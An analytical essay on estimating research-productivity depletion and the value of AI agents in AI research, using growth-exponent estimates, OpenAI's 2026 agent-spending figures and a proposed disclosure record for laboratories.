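When research effort and productivity both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates determines r = γ/β, where γ is the exponent on research effort, but the data don't determine γ or β separately. For American productivity, r is about 0.27. Every pair of exponents with that ratio fits steady growth equally well, but different pairs imply different rates of depletion.

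| γ | β | Growth rate if effort doubles today | Growth rate once productivity has doubled, with today's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 2.0 times today's | 8% of today's |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.4 times today's | 28% of today's |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.15 times today's | 60% of today's |

Only departures from steady growth can separate these cases, and there have been few. Erdil and colleagues report a correlation of 0.974 between the American series for productivity and for research effort. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between the series reduces the effective sample from n to n(1 − ρ²), so 67 years of data carry about as much information as three or four independent observations. When they estimated both exponents together, they got a β of 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. A 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 10, which covers all three rows above.

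The usual figure of about 3.1 is more precise only because it assumes that γ is 1.

Research effort is also hard to measure. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That number depends on whose work is counted. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who say the chip result does not hold under reasonable changes to the measure of effort. Bloom and his co-authors gave up on a study of the falling price of light because they could not count all the research that contributed to it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. If true effort grew half as fast as the measured series, r would double, and β would halve for any given γ.

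The measure of output matters just as much. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed American companies' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, while companies' growth, after accounting for growth in their patents, had declined. The same economy therefore shows depletion when output is measured by productivity but not when it is measured by patents. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, though, because changes in the law and in company strategy can alter how many patents companies file.

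Estimates from older studies vary even more widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates that range from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research effort and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing knowledge. In the notation used here, the second range puts β between about 1 and −0.4. A negative β would mean that past discoveries make later ones easier.

Different methods can give different values of r from the same dataset. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues' full statistical model gives 0.83. In the simplest case of self-improving software, progress would accelerate if r were 2.4 and slow down if it were 0.83.

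For AI research the series are shorter and the assumptions carry more weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate r from OpenAI's growth after 2022. They use continuous growth rates of 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, and give compute a weight of 0.67:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

OpenAI also draws on outside research, which has probably grown more slowly. If that halved the growth of total effort, r would be 1.9. If AI researchers multiply while compute stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill's correction for the shortage of compute divides 0.96 by three, giving 0.32. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well labour can replace compute conflict, so the size of that correction is uncertain. The three values of r (0.96, 1.9 and 0.32) all use the same output figure. *How quick and big would a software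 intelligence explosion be?* gives a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

### Why spending is a poor guide to value

If yields are so hard to interpret, spending might seem a better guide, since a company that gets little from agents should not spend much on them. Cunningham's result, that elasticity equals expenditure divided by value at the best budget, shows why a small agent budget is weak evidence of a small contribution. If a company spends E on agents with an elasticity of ε, their value is

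V = E/ε

An elasticity of 0.1 therefore means that agents bring in ten times what they cost. The first dollars earn a great deal, but returns fall so steeply that the company soon stops increasing its spending, because another dollar would only pay for itself.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on agents with an elasticity of 0.1 and $9 million on people with an elasticity of 0.6. If both budgets are at their best level, the agents bring in $10 million and the people $15 million. Agents then account for 10% of the spending but 40% of the value. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes capital's share of research spending as one measure of automation. On Cunningham's reasoning, that share could stay low while agents produced much of the value, so it needs to be used with other measures.

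### OpenAI's figures on agent use

OpenAI's September 2026 post gives unusually detailed figures on agent spending inside a laboratory. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

These two figures give a minimum for the average. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 even if the rest use nothing. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, a day's human work costs $1,200, so agents would account for at least 44% of the combined spending on wages and agents. OpenAI probably pays more than METR assumes. If it pays $4,000 a day, the minimum share is 19%.

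Neither share is tiny, so OpenAI is no longer an especially good example of a small agent budget with a large benefit, at least when agent spending is compared with wages. Including experiment compute in the comparison would shrink the share again. The benefit is unknown because OpenAI reports spending and activity but not the value of the resulting research. Average spending of $940 a day would imply $9,400 of value a day per researcher if the elasticity were 0.1, and about $1,200 if it were 0.8.

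The activity figures don't narrow this range much. OpenAI says its agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but this measures running time rather than useful output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

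The rapid growth in spending is also ambiguous. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart, in which median spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose the elasticity in June was 0.1, so that $150 of agent work produced $1,500 of value, a net gain of $1,350. If researchers could have kept using the old model, their net gain after the switch should have been at least as large, so $600 of spending must have produced at least $1,950 of value. The fourfold rise in spending is therefore consistent with as little as a 30% rise in value, if the elasticity rose to about 0.31, or with a fourfold rise in value, if the elasticity stayed at 0.1.

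### Where the spending formula can fail

**The budget may not be optimal.** If the last dollar spent brings in m dollars instead of one, the formula becomes V = mE/ε. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes most users as hesitant and a few as comfortable running many agents. For a hesitant researcher, m might be 3, so the basic formula would understate the value by a factor of three. A researcher who never sees the bill might keep spending until m falls to 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.1, agents would then be worth only twice what they cost.

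Customer prices may also overstate OpenAI's own costs. If the work costs OpenAI a quarter of the listed price, its best budget has m = 0.25 at listed prices, and an elasticity of 0.1 implies $2.50 of value per listed dollar. That correction would be too large if the company is short of chips, because the true cost of running an agent is then the value of the other work those chips could have done.

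**The formula adds the value of agents to the value of people as if the two were separate.** In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, the two overlap, so what an agent finds by itself overstates what it adds to people's work. If agents and people need each other, what an agent finds by itself could understate what it adds.

Value may also rise faster or more slowly than the score on a task. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) suggests combining score and spending in a utility function, but someone must then decide what a higher score is worth. If value rises with the square of the score, a score elasticity of 0.1 becomes a value elasticity of 0.2, and agents are worth five times their cost instead of ten times.

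All of these calculations need an elasticity from somewhere else, such as an experiment that varies the budget. Spending alone can't supply it.

### The minimum record

Chan and colleagues consider researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and capital's share of spending relatively straightforward for companies to track. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly published as totals for the whole industry. OpenAI itself says that companies should have to track publicly how far AI is automating AI research. Such figures would cover much of the spending side. To estimate depletion, a laboratory would also need to publish the following for each research campaign:

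- **The problems:** a dated list, fixed before the first attempt, with difficulty ratings and a random part set aside for later models.
- **Every attempt:** the model, harness, restrictions and budget, including attempts that failed or stopped early.
- **The inputs:** tokens read and written, chip-hours, prices, and human hours spent choosing problems, guiding agents and checking results.
- **The results:** what the agent solved, when it did so, how someone checked it, and which recent discoveries it used.
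- **A rerun:** an unchanged older model and harness on a random sample of the unsolved problems, with the original token and experiment budgets, both with and without the new literature.
- **New problems:** a separate list of those that earlier results opened up.

One rerun shows how far A's hit rate fell. The laboratory would need a second campaign and another rerun to see whether the rate kept falling by the same proportion or had already reached its floor. The record would still cover only agents, so comparing their depletion with people's would require people to work on the same problems, as in the matched-start comparison.

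Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the calculation needs the inputs and counts of problems, attempts and solutions, but not the discoveries themselves. A company could publish the counts, keep the results private and let an outside auditor check the counts against the results.
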